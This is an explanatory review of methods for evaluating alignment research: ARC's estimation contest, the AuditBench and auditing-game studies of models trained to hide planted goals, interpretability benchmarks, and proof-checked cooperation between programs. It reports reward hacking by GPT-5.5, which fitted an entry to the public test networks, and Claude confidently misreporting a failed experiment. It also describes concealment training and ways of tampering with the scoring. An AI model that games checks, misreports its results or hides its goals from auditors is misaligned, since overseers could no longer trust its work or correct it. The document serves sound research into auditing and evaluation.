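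ARC believes the conjecture mainly because a large discrepancy should have a cause. Suppose simple reasoning predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 50% of inputs, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling about 10,000 inputs can detect the difference. The cause might be that parts of the circuit share inputs and are therefore correlated, which an explanation can include. Or it might be that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. An algorithm given this fact can check each combination directly. ARC asks only for a match with sampling because some networks have little structure to exploit, but it expects much larger gains on trained networks.

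The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the correct average for the algorithm to copy. ARC closed it by requiring the algorithm to accurately answer randomly chosen questions about the same network. There are too many possible questions for a short explanation to list the answers. A more practical version also requires that someone can find the explanation by building it up during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. Developers would then pay roughly twice as much for a model.

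### Cumulant propagation

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by an n×n table of weights, then replaces every negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU). The network's width is n, and its depth is the number of layers. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over random inputs from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

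Their algorithm starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, an approximate distribution of the numbers inside the network, without ever running the network on an input. It describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first cumulants are averages, and the second are variances and covariances, which measure how much the numbers vary and how far they vary together. The higher cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian.

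A small example shows where the errors come from. Applying ReLU to a standard Gaussian variable gives a variable with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. Suppose a neuron in the second layer subtracts half of one such variable from another, independent one. The result has a mean of about 0.20 and a variance of 0.341 × (1 + ¼) = 0.426. Treating it as Gaussian gives an estimated mean of 0.372 after the next ReLU. The true mean is 0.323, and the estimate is wrong because a combination of only two such variables is far from Gaussian. Including the third cumulant, which measures skew, lowers the estimate to 0.359.

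A neuron in a wide network combines hundreds of numbers, and these sums are usually much closer to Gaussian. The averages and covariances then give a good first estimate, which higher cumulants improve. But each higher order requires far more computation, because a layer of width 256 has 65,536 second cumulants, nearly 17 million third cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth cumulants. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to represent the highest-order cumulants, which reduces the running time by a factor of about the width.

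For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activations instead of ReLU, they proved that this method reaches a mean squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε², if ε² is at most about 1/n². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the method's advantage grows with the width n. They also tested ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 256. Their algorithms beat sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the FLOPs (single arithmetic operations, such as an addition or multiplication).

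The results on rare events matter more for safety. Sampling with N inputs is almost useless for events with a probability far below 1/N. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's summary of the paper, reports that with similar computation, the new algorithm sometimes estimated to within 30% probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/N. However, it often took longer than sampling because the researchers had not adapted it to run efficiently on hardware.

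Depth is a more serious weakness, since each layer's approximation adds to the errors from earlier layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest cumulant order. With K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by eight.

ARC had published the basic method in 2022. It says that trying to beat sampling led it to the details that made the method accurate, which is some evidence that a numerical target can help even theoretical research.

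### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC then opened the problem to the public with AIcrowd, a company that hosts research competitions. Contestants submit a program that receives a random network's weights and estimates the average output of every neuron in the last layer. The contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, allows any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expected the best methods to be mechanistic.

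No formula gives the correct answer, so AIcrowd approximates it by running each network on a very large number of random inputs. A program's score on each network is

score = mean squared error × max(0.1, computation used ÷ budget)

and AIcrowd averages this over many networks. Lower scores are better. An entry that exceeds its budget on a network receives the score for predicting all zeros. To count the computation, contestants do their arithmetic through a library called flopscope.

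| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Budget per network, in FLOPs | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Prizes | none | $50,000 | $100,000 |

One run of a Phase 1 network takes about 2 × 32 × 256² = 4.2 million FLOPs, so the budget covers roughly 65,000 runs. The budgets for the other two rounds allow about the same number. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) puts the computation used to produce the reference answers at about 15,000 times the Phase 1 budget, or roughly a billion runs.

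The second factor in the formula keeps contestants from improving their score by sampling more. The variance of a neuron's output in Phase 1 is about 0.04, so sampling 65,000 inputs gives a squared error of about 0.04/65,000 = 6.2 × 10⁻⁷, and the factor is 1. Sampling 6,500 inputs gives ten times the error and a factor of 0.1, so the score is the same. To improve the score, a contestant has to get more accuracy per operation.

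ARC encouraged contestants to use language models as much as they liked, and treated this as part of the experiment. A program can score every attempt, as with the problems given to AlphaEvolve, and ARC was excited that hill-climbing might now solve some of its core problems. It also warned that a contestant could cheat the operation counter, for instance by changing the counts in memory.

### Sampling wins the published field

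In the warm-up, the leading entries appeared to combine ARC's third-order cumulant method with small trained networks. ARC then raised the depth from 8 layers to 32, where its own method was weak, hoping to prompt better mechanistic ideas. But AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) acknowledges that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling.

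Most of the detail comes from *A technique census of Phase 1*, in which a participant used a language model to help compare the write-ups contestants posted. The scores in the table are from the public leaderboard.

| Entry | Approach | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Team Puffi, second entry | Purely mechanistic | 16.5 |
| Reference | Plain sampling | 6.47 |
| Team SOX | Sampling, with shortcuts for predictable neurons | 1.55 |
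| skye_nygaard | Fixed set of input directions | 1.55 |
| kaileh57 | Fixed directions, leaving out inactive neurons | 0.97 |
| Team Puffi, main entry | Fixed directions with a mechanistic correction | 0.91 |
| ednacob | Unpublished | 0.18 |

The fixed sets exploit the fact that doubling an input to these networks exactly doubles the output. Contestants can therefore account for an input's length exactly and need only average over directions. Evenly spread directions do this better than random ones. At least four teams built the same set of 66,048 directions, which consists of 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. The angle between any two directions from different groups has a cosine of 1/16 or −1/16. skye_nygaard (2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than plain sampling with this approach. According to the census, kaileh57 later proved that, for an idealised version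 of the networks, no fixed set of that size with non-negative weights can do more than about 0.02% better than this one.

Using a fixed set of inputs involves no randomness, but it isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that a mechanistic method must not assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Averaging a network's outputs on 66,048 well-chosen inputs relies on that assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a random network, but a trained model could behave differently on a rare input outside the set.

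The mechanistic methods failed mostly because of the networks' depth. One participant measured ARC's third-order algorithm and found that its advantage over sampling fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32 layers, where the algorithm also became unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

Mechanistic calculations were more useful as aids to sampling. Team SOX used a quick calculation to find neurons that are almost always on or off, and used its samples for the uncertain ones. Team Puffi calculated what the average activity in the ninth layer should be and compared it with the average over its chosen inputs. The difference indicated how unrepresentative those inputs were, and correcting for it reduced the final error by 17.6%.

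These write-ups may not be representative of all the entries. One contestant scanned 1,405 graded entries and found 864 that scored better than his own, nearly all without a description. Contestants competing for the score prizes had good reason to keep their methods secret. The agreement between teams is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them relied heavily on language models. One entrant, who said he had not written or edited any code himself, suspected that using these models led contestants to similar solutions.

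### Fitted tests and vanished scores

The competition also produced several cases of reward hacking. In one case, a participant called violeta had GPT-5.5 repeatedly improve an entry and noticed that the score had suddenly become much better. A second language model checked the work and found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the entry to the public test networks. The participant then banned this and added checks.

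In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, another contestant, marius_binner, pointed to an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. He thought this was very unlikely to be chance. The organisers replied that they would decide the prizes using only newly generated networks, so a program that recognises particular public networks would gain nothing. This is a strong held-out test, since the organisers can generate as many new networks as they need.

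Errors in the operation counter affect every network equally, so using new networks does not protect against them. The contestant mliston found that flopscope did not count the additions in one kind of matrix operation, which in effect doubled the budget. His best public score relied on this error, but he reported it and did not select that entry for the final evaluation. In Phase 2, AIcrowd prohibited all computation outside flopscope. It also planned to fix other errors that participants had reported and rescore the affected entries.

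The two best scores on the Phase 1 leaderboard, about 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, were far ahead of the rest. Even with the largest discount for low computation, the first requires a squared error of at most 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Plain sampling would need over 40 million runs to reach that, more than 600 times the budget. According to the census, both entries disappeared when AIcrowd rescored the leaderboard, and nobody has publicly explained how they worked. One of their authors reappeared in the middle of the ranking with another entry. The new leader, ednacob, is 35 times better than plain sampling and about five times better than any published method. That could be a real discovery or another scoring error, and the leaderboard alone isn't enough to tell which.

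### A prize at ARC's discretion

Contestants are asked to make accurate estimates with little computation, and the score measures exactly that. But ARC runs the competition to find ideas it can build on, and the score is only a proxy for that. ARC therefore set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the algorithmic contribution that it judges to most improve understanding of the problem. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say that it is less interested in methods that depend heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code from a language model. It planned to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and look for the one in which new mechanistic ideas had improved performance most. Contestants could use language models freely, but had to say so and label any explanation they had not checked.

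Several Phase 1 entries show why a separate prize was necessary. One contestant found that multiplying a simple mechanistic estimate by 0.992 reduced its squared error by about two thirds, making it as accurate as ARC's third-order method with a five-hundredth of the compute. Another team independently found almost the same multiplier, but nobody has derived it mathematically.

A second example comes from keenanpepper, who listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. He designed the entry's whole method around a trained component, and about ninety experiments went into it. When he finally removed the component, which had used 61% of the computation, the predictions changed only in the fifth significant figure.

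Team Puffi's second entry had the opposite problem. The team found a compact way to approximate the fourth cumulants. At 32 layers, this reduced the error by 77% compared with ARC's third-order method and by 48% compared with its fourth-order method, using about a two-hundredth of the fourth-order method's computation. ARC had asked for this kind of advance, but the entry's score was more than twice as bad as that of plain sampling, so a search that kept only the best-scoring programs would have discarded it.

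Before the competition, a reader of the paper asked ARC whether a system like AlphaEvolve could work on the problem, and worried that an algorithm could score well without any theoretical basis. ARC answered that it could probably extract useful insights from any algorithm with a very low error for the amount of computation it used, but that this remained to be seen. This is plausible for the fixed directions, where a high score led to a theorem. But the theorem is about where to place sample points, and helps little with predicting behaviour that nobody has sampled.

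For Phase 2, ARC and AIcrowd changed the networks to make mechanistic methods more competitive. One participant had found that, given equal computation, a simple mechanistic method loses its advantage over plain sampling at about 32 layers in networks of width 256, and at 48 or more in networks of width 1,024. The Phase 2 networks have 16 layers and a width of 1,024, so they are well within the range where the mechanistic method beats plain sampling. In one early write-up, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), the final estimate was 75% mechanistic and 25% sampled.

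Phase 2 closed on 17 October. A participant expected AIcrowd to announce the winners on 15 November. As of early December 2026, however, neither organiser seems to have published the final ranking of either phase, and ARC does not seem to have awarded its discretionary prizes or said what it learned. The public scores show that people working with language models could improve greatly on plain sampling within weeks. It is still unclear whether they also produced the understanding that ARC wanted.

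### From random networks to trained ones

ARC starts with random networks because a trained network begins as one, even though nobody needs to know whether a random network is safe. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each training step. ARC also argues that trained networks keep the disorder of random ones and add structure to it, so researchers who cannot analyse the disorder will not know whether they have missed something important.

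The current method relies on randomness to keep the higher cumulants small. Training can make some of them important, and an algorithm that drops those may be badly wrong. At a width of 256, each layer has billions of fourth cumulants, so the algorithm would need advice about which to keep. One ARC researcher writes that the group does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. He also notes that someone could in principle disguise a program so thoroughly that its finished code reveals only its inputs and outputs. ARC hopes to avoid this difficulty by recording structure as training creates it.

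Another gap is that the competition's Gaussian inputs follow a simple formula, whereas the requests people send to a chatbot do not. ARC is willing to learn about those requests from samples, reasoning that training may have shaped a model to look good to its developers but has not shaped the world that way. ARC has done little concrete work on this so far.

A competition on trained networks would also be harder to score fairly. ARC expects that contestants would train predictors on many example networks in advance, and that these predictors would be hard to beat with mechanistic methods. Such a predictor could be accurate on typical networks without explaining any of them, and might fail on an unusual one.

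In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was returning to lead ARC and estimated that it had about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He regards the programme as a specific bet that can fail, and thinks that if it does, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He is hiring someone to automate as much of the research as possible. In reply to a question, he said that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. His example of a major milestone was AlgZoo, a collection of tiny models, one of which has only 432 parameters.

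## Tests in which the researchers planted the answer

Researchers who claim to have found a trained model's goal, or the steps by which it reaches an answer, usually have nothing to check the claim against. One way around this is to train a secret, a goal or an internal mechanism of their choosing into a network, give the network to people or programs that don't know what was planted, and count how often they find it. The field calls such networks model organisms, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

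### Auditing games

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025 and called it an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking and to conceal this goal. Four teams of people who did not know the goal then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it.

Three wins in four games are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and the teams could not play again once they knew the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an attempt to get better statistics by using AI agents, which start every game afresh. An agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of its games and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel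 and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They warn that the result may be unrepresentative because they had also used this game to develop the agent.

The same team tested two other agents. One writes a test for a named behaviour, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of exploratory conversations. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

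### AuditBench

A handful of model organisms is not enough to test whether an auditing tool works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, covering 14 behaviours. One model flatters every user, another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and a third subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The team planted each behaviour in two ways, then used two kinds of training to stop the model admitting it, which produced four models per behaviour. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about researchers who had observed the behaviour. Before the concealment training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. Sheshadri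 and colleagues report that the stronger kind of concealment training reduced these figures to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. The researchers tell it that they planted something but not what. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then submits up to ten guesses. The team ran 16 audits of every model with each set of tools, or 896 audits per set.

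| What the agent could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Conversation, with the model's internal activity pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and many replies whose opening words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
| Conversation and many messages the model writes in the user's role | 53.2% |
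| Conversation and many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the same three techniques scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than conversation alone.

### What counts as a match

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades each audit. It receives a description of the planted behaviour and the agent's guesses, and returns 1 if any guess strongly implies the true behaviour and 0 otherwise. Its instructions rule out vague guesses. For example, one planted behaviour is to express scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. The guess "the model has political biases" should get 0, and "the model argues against AI laws when a user mentions a particular bill" should get 1.

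With conversation alone, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits of one model (6%). With a tool that lists concepts active inside the network, it found the behaviour in 8 of 16 (50%). The tool's overall score is the average of 56 such success rates, so a score of 35.5% corresponds to about 318 successful audits out of 896, and 58.0% to about 520. If the audits were independent, the standard error of the lower score would be 1.6 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because the suite has only 14 behaviours and success varies greatly between them. The best tool's lead over plain conversation is much too large to be noise of this sort, but the order of the top three tools could easily change with different behaviours.

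Allowing ten guesses makes it easier to score well. If each of ten independent guesses had only a 4% chance of being right, at least one would be right in about a third of audits. A company that used such an agent on a real model would have to follow up all ten. The score also doesn't penalize false alarms. Every model in the suite has a planted behaviour, so the score doesn't measure what the agent would report on a model without one. Anthropic has set up a different game that can measure this, in which an auditor receives three models trained to sabotage work and two harmless ones, and has to say which are which.

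The grading is harsh in another respect. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, so an agent can find a genuine problem that nobody planted and get no credit for it.

### Evidence the agents failed to use

Many audits failed even though a tool had produced the right evidence. One model presents hard-coded test answers as complete solutions to impossible programming problems. Its list of active concepts included the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model grows peppier as a conversation continues. Summaries of its Petri audits described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

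Tools can also distract agents. With conversation alone, the agents found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits. With the Petri summaries, they found it in only 37, because they relied on the summaries and explored less. But the summaries helped them find deference to mistaken users in 41 audits, compared with 17 without them. The score therefore depends on both the tool and the agent using it, and the tools might rank differently with a more capable agent.

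Interpretability tools, which read or alter a network's internal activity, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. Surprisingly, the tools lowered the rate by between 3 and 4 points after the stronger concealment training, even though concealment training had targeted only what the models say. In the discussion of *AuditBench* on LessWrong, one reader called this a meaningful blow to the hope of using such tools for auditing. Another replied that it counts mainly against current tools and much less against better ones not yet found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also reports no clear gains for auditing agents from current tools.

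Anthropic had earlier found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning the original auditing game. The two findings may be compatible, because the model in that game had also learned its goal from documents, and the tools do help on such models.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) has since taken the top score with an add-on that trains a model to report behaviours it has learned. The paper reports a success rate of 59% for the add-on, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best interpretability tool. Sheshadri and colleagues measured 58% for their own best tool, so the add-on's lead could be either six points or one point.

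### Planted circuits

Other researchers plant a mechanism instead of a behaviour. A circuit is the part of a network that does a particular job, such as completing "Mary and John went out, and John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding circuits. Nobody knows the true circuit for most networks, so the researchers use a causal test. They leave the proposed circuit alone and replace the signals on every other connection with those from a sentence that has a different answer. If the circuit does the job, the network should still give the original answer.

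Let m be the margin by which the network prefers the right name to the other one. The score is

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the whole network − m with nothing)

where "with nothing" means that every connection carries the replacement signal. Suppose the whole network prefers "Mary" by 4, the fully replaced one prefers "John" by 2, and the circuit keeps a preference for "Mary" of 3.4. Faithfulness is then (3.4 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.9. A method could score well just by proposing an enormous circuit, so the benchmark tests ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measures the average distance from 1.

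Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to use a circuit they had chosen. They took the idea from *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of 85 small networks with known circuits and one more for the task with the names. Because they knew the circuit, they could measure directly how often a method ranks a connection inside it above one outside it. Guessing should score 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

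| Method | Distance from full faithfulness in GPT-2 (lower is better) | Ranking against the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Gradient-based estimate (EAP-IG-activations) | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes, which use no causal test | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Exact patching replaces each connection's signal and records how much the answer changes. It did best in GPT-2 but ranked the planted circuit's connections worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave this slow method too few examples, and that testing connections separately misses their joint effects. The random ranking's 0.44 averages only three draws, so differences of a few hundredths mean little, but the drop to 0.28 is probably not due to chance. The two columns come from different networks, so we can't tell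 from them which test is better, but they are some evidence that a method can pass the causal test without being good at finding the mechanism.

The second half of *MIB* tests methods for finding individual steps of a calculation inside a network. For example, people carry a 1 when they add 17 and 25, but not when they add 30 and 47. If a researcher has found where a network stores the carry, copying that piece of activity from the second sum into the first should make the network answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. On addition, the best average for Llama 3.1 was 54%, from a method that learns from the hypothesised algorithm, while swapping the whole list of activity values gave 35%. For Gemma 2, every method was near chance. Mueller and colleagues point out that these networks may not use a carry. A low score here could therefore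 also mean that the hypothesis is wrong, whereas in a network with a planted carry it would mean that the method had failed.

### Planted features

*MIB* reported disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, which are among the most widely studied interpretability tools. These convert the list of numbers describing a network's activity at some point into a much longer list that is mostly zeros. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, stands for one concept. When researchers tried to locate the answer to grade-school science questions in Gemma 2, swapping these features produced the predicted answer 70% of the time on average, compared with 82% for swapping the original numbers.

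No one knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders by proxies. *SAEBench* (2025) uses eight, one of which measures how accurately a few features reveal an attribute such as the language of a text or a person's profession (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026). *SAEBench* evaluated more than 200 autoencoders and found that gains on the usual proxies did not reliably lead to gains on practical tasks.

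Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, replaced the language model with artificial data. They gave each of 16,384 concepts a direction in a 768-dimensional space and generated each data point by adding up the directions of the few dozen active concepts. The autoencoder receives only these sums. Some concepts tend to occur together, and some can occur only with a broader one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

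The benchmark scores each feature by matching it with the planted concept whose direction is closest and calculating how well the feature detects that concept. Suppose a concept is active in 1,000 data points, and its matched feature is active in 900, of which 855 contain the concept. Precision is 855/900 = 0.95, recall is 855/1,000 = 0.855, and their harmonic mean, called F1, is 0.90. The benchmark averages F1 over all features. The best published design reached 0.88, while logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on the correct labels, reached 0.97.

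Because the planted concepts are known, the benchmark also shows that reconstruction accuracy is a bad proxy for learning them. Reconstruction accuracy is how closely an autoencoder rebuilds the original activity, which researchers can measure in real models too. The design that recovered the planted concepts best rebuilt the activity poorly, and another design rebuilt it well by exploiting overlaps between directions, without learning the concepts.

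### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Researchers plant a behaviour with short training aimed at it, whereas a natural behaviour may develop over months from many influences. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may make their models too easy a test. They cite Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network's activity.

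*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested models that had learned false facts from invented documents. Asking such a model whether it held any "surprising beliefs" was an effective way to find the false fact, because words like "surprising" were far more common in the documents than in ordinary text. The paper advises anyone who builds an auditing game to look for such shortcuts and to keep the documents from calling the planted fact surprising.

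AuditBench's best tool may benefit from something similar. It has the model continue raw text, and half of the models learned their behaviour from raw text. On those models it succeeded in about 85% of audits. Its overall score of 58.0% implies a success rate of about 31% on the other half, which learned from conversations. On the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool beat plain conversation with the model by more than 2.1 points. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise concludes that the way a model organism is trained strongly affects how interpretable it is.

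No study seems to have scored the same tools on both planted and naturally arising behaviour. This would be hard to do because there is no list of a model's natural behaviours to score against. One could rerun the tools on old models whose faults were discovered later, but there are few of these, and the auditing agents' training data may describe the faults. The closest thing to a comparison is the use of Anthropic's agents on Claude 4, where they found behaviours that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into a state of "spiritual bliss". The agents can therefore find natural behaviour, but nobody knows what share of it they found.

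To address this objection, Sheshadri and colleagues vary the training, because no one knows which recipe most resembles future models, and they advise testing every tool on many kinds of altered model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tries to measure the problem by using a classifier to predict whether the altered model or the original wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. If the classifier is right only half the time, the planting has left no obvious trace in the writing. A second check looks for traces in the model's internal activity. Both checks assume that a naturally misaligned model would look much like the original, which is uncertain.

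Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have the strongest reply, though it supports a narrower claim. Sparse autoencoders assume that concepts are directions, and the artificial data is built to make this true. An autoencoder design that fails on this data is unlikely to work on a real model, so the benchmark can rule out methods even if it cannot show that they work on real models. The same reasoning would apply to audits if planted behaviours were always easier to find than natural ones. That is plausible for most of AuditBench but not certain, because its models were trained not to confess and some natural flaws are obvious.

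### Automated search against a planted answer

Once researchers have planted an answer, a program can score attempts to find it, and an AI can repeatedly try to raise the score. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes Chanin's attempt at this with SynthSAEBench. Claude Opus 4.6 ran in a loop, each time choosing an idea, training an autoencoder for about 20 minutes and writing a report. Overnight it raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95. After another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, it reached 0.97, matching the classifier that had the correct labels. The average match between learned and planted directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect and about 0.87 may be the limit for an autoencoder of that size.

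One of the improvements came from a 2010 paper on an older technique that Chanin had not heard of. Claude found the paper, adapted its algorithm and tested it unprompted. Claude was less careful with negative results. In one round, a bug prevented the experiment from testing anything, but Claude confidently reported that the idea did not work.

Chanin has not been able to show that the gains carry over to language models. The new algorithm seemed to fail on them at its original setting, and at gentler settings any effect could not be distinguished from the noise in SAEBench, where a proper test of one change can cost more than $1,000. He suspects that Claude partly fitted its design to the one artificial dataset, and he plans to generate others with different properties. A reader had run the same experiment two weeks earlier and reached 0.989 with a different method, also untested on language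 models. Another commenter, whose team had used AlphaEvolve to look for better probes, wrote that a large early improvement in their search had come from "climbing randomness", though the team had kept a held-out test for its main results.

Nobody seems to have published a similar search against an auditing score, and one likely reason is the amount of compute it would take. Scoring a single tool on AuditBench takes 896 audits of 25,000 tokens each, or 22 million tokens from the auditor alone, and a search might need thousands of scores. Full audits took too much compute for Sheshadri and colleagues even when they were tuning their tools by hand. They instead used 12 of the models and a proxy that needs less compute, in which a judge who knows the planted behaviour decides whether a tool's output contains evidence of it. But good evidence often didn't help their agents, so a search on this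 proxy could produce tools that are no use in an audit. The search would also favour tools that pick up any trace the planting left behind, and on models trained from carelessly written documents it might find little more than the question about surprising beliefs.

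## Proof checkers as evaluators for alignment theory

Researchers can score a search for hidden behaviour only if they planted the behaviour first. A program can check a mathematical proof without a known answer, because it can verify every step. Part of alignment research consists of theorems, for instance about when an oversight scheme would expose a dishonest AI system, and a proof checker can act as the evaluator for these.

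### How a proof checker scores a proof

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* explains that Lean relies on a correspondence between statements and types, the labels that tell a programming language what kind of value to expect. A proof of a statement is a program of the matching type. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes a program that takes two numbers, with evidence that they equal 2a and 2b, and returns evidence that their sum equals 2(a + b). Lean checks that the program would return this evidence for any two even numbers, without trying particular ones.

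Only a small core of Lean, called the kernel, has to be free of errors for the verdict to be reliable. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that other programs can also recheck an exported proof independently. A false theorem could still get through, but this is very unlikely. An evaluator built on Lean must reject proofs that use the keyword "sorry", which lets an author skip a step, or extra axioms, which let an author assume anything.

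Lean gives no partial credit, which is its main drawback for a search. A proof that lacks one step out of a thousand fails, as does an empty file. A search can split a theorem into smaller claims and count how many it has proved, but the last claim may contain all the difficulty, or be false. Lean also doesn't measure importance, so it accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 on the same terms as a proof of a famous conjecture.

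### Programs that predict each other by proof

One problem from the theory of agents has an exact and fast evaluator. It concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whichever the other chooses, so two rational players get 1 point each when they could have had 2.

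*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a version of the game in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they move. This matters for alignment because AI systems may one day interact with access to each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against a copy with one extra comment in its code. The paper's program FairBot instead looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

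Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. The theorem states that if the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then they also prove S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and so will cooperate itself, which makes S true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this, so by Löb's theorem they prove S, and both programs cooperate.

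Finding this out does not require searching for the proof. FairBot is what Barasz and colleagues call a modal agent, a program whose moves depend only on what is provable about its opponents' moves. A computer can work out each match between modal agents on a series of levels, numbered from 0. On any level, a statement counts as provable if it is true on every lower level. Level 0 has no levels below it, so every statement counts as provable there, even a false one. After a few levels the moves stop changing, and these settled moves are the ones the programs actually make.

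When FairBot plays itself, "my opponent cooperates" counts as provable on level 0, so both programs cooperate there. On level 1 the statement is provable because it is true on level 0, the only lower level, so both cooperate again. The same holds on every higher level.

DefectBot always defects. On level 0, even "DefectBot cooperates" counts as provable, so FairBot cooperates. On level 1, the statement no longer counts as provable because DefectBot defected on level 0. FairBot therefore defects on level 1 and every higher level, so the result is mutual defection.

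FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and so scores one point less than it would by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds a second proof, that its opponent defects against DefectBot. For the second proof it may also assume that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, which in the calculation means ignoring level 0. The table shows the first program's move on each level.

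| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect |

Two of the researchers wrote a program that checked the paper's results. A FunSearch-style search could use such a program to score thousands of candidate agents against a list of opponents. The scoring would have no noise, and it would use the actual outcome of each match, not a proxy.

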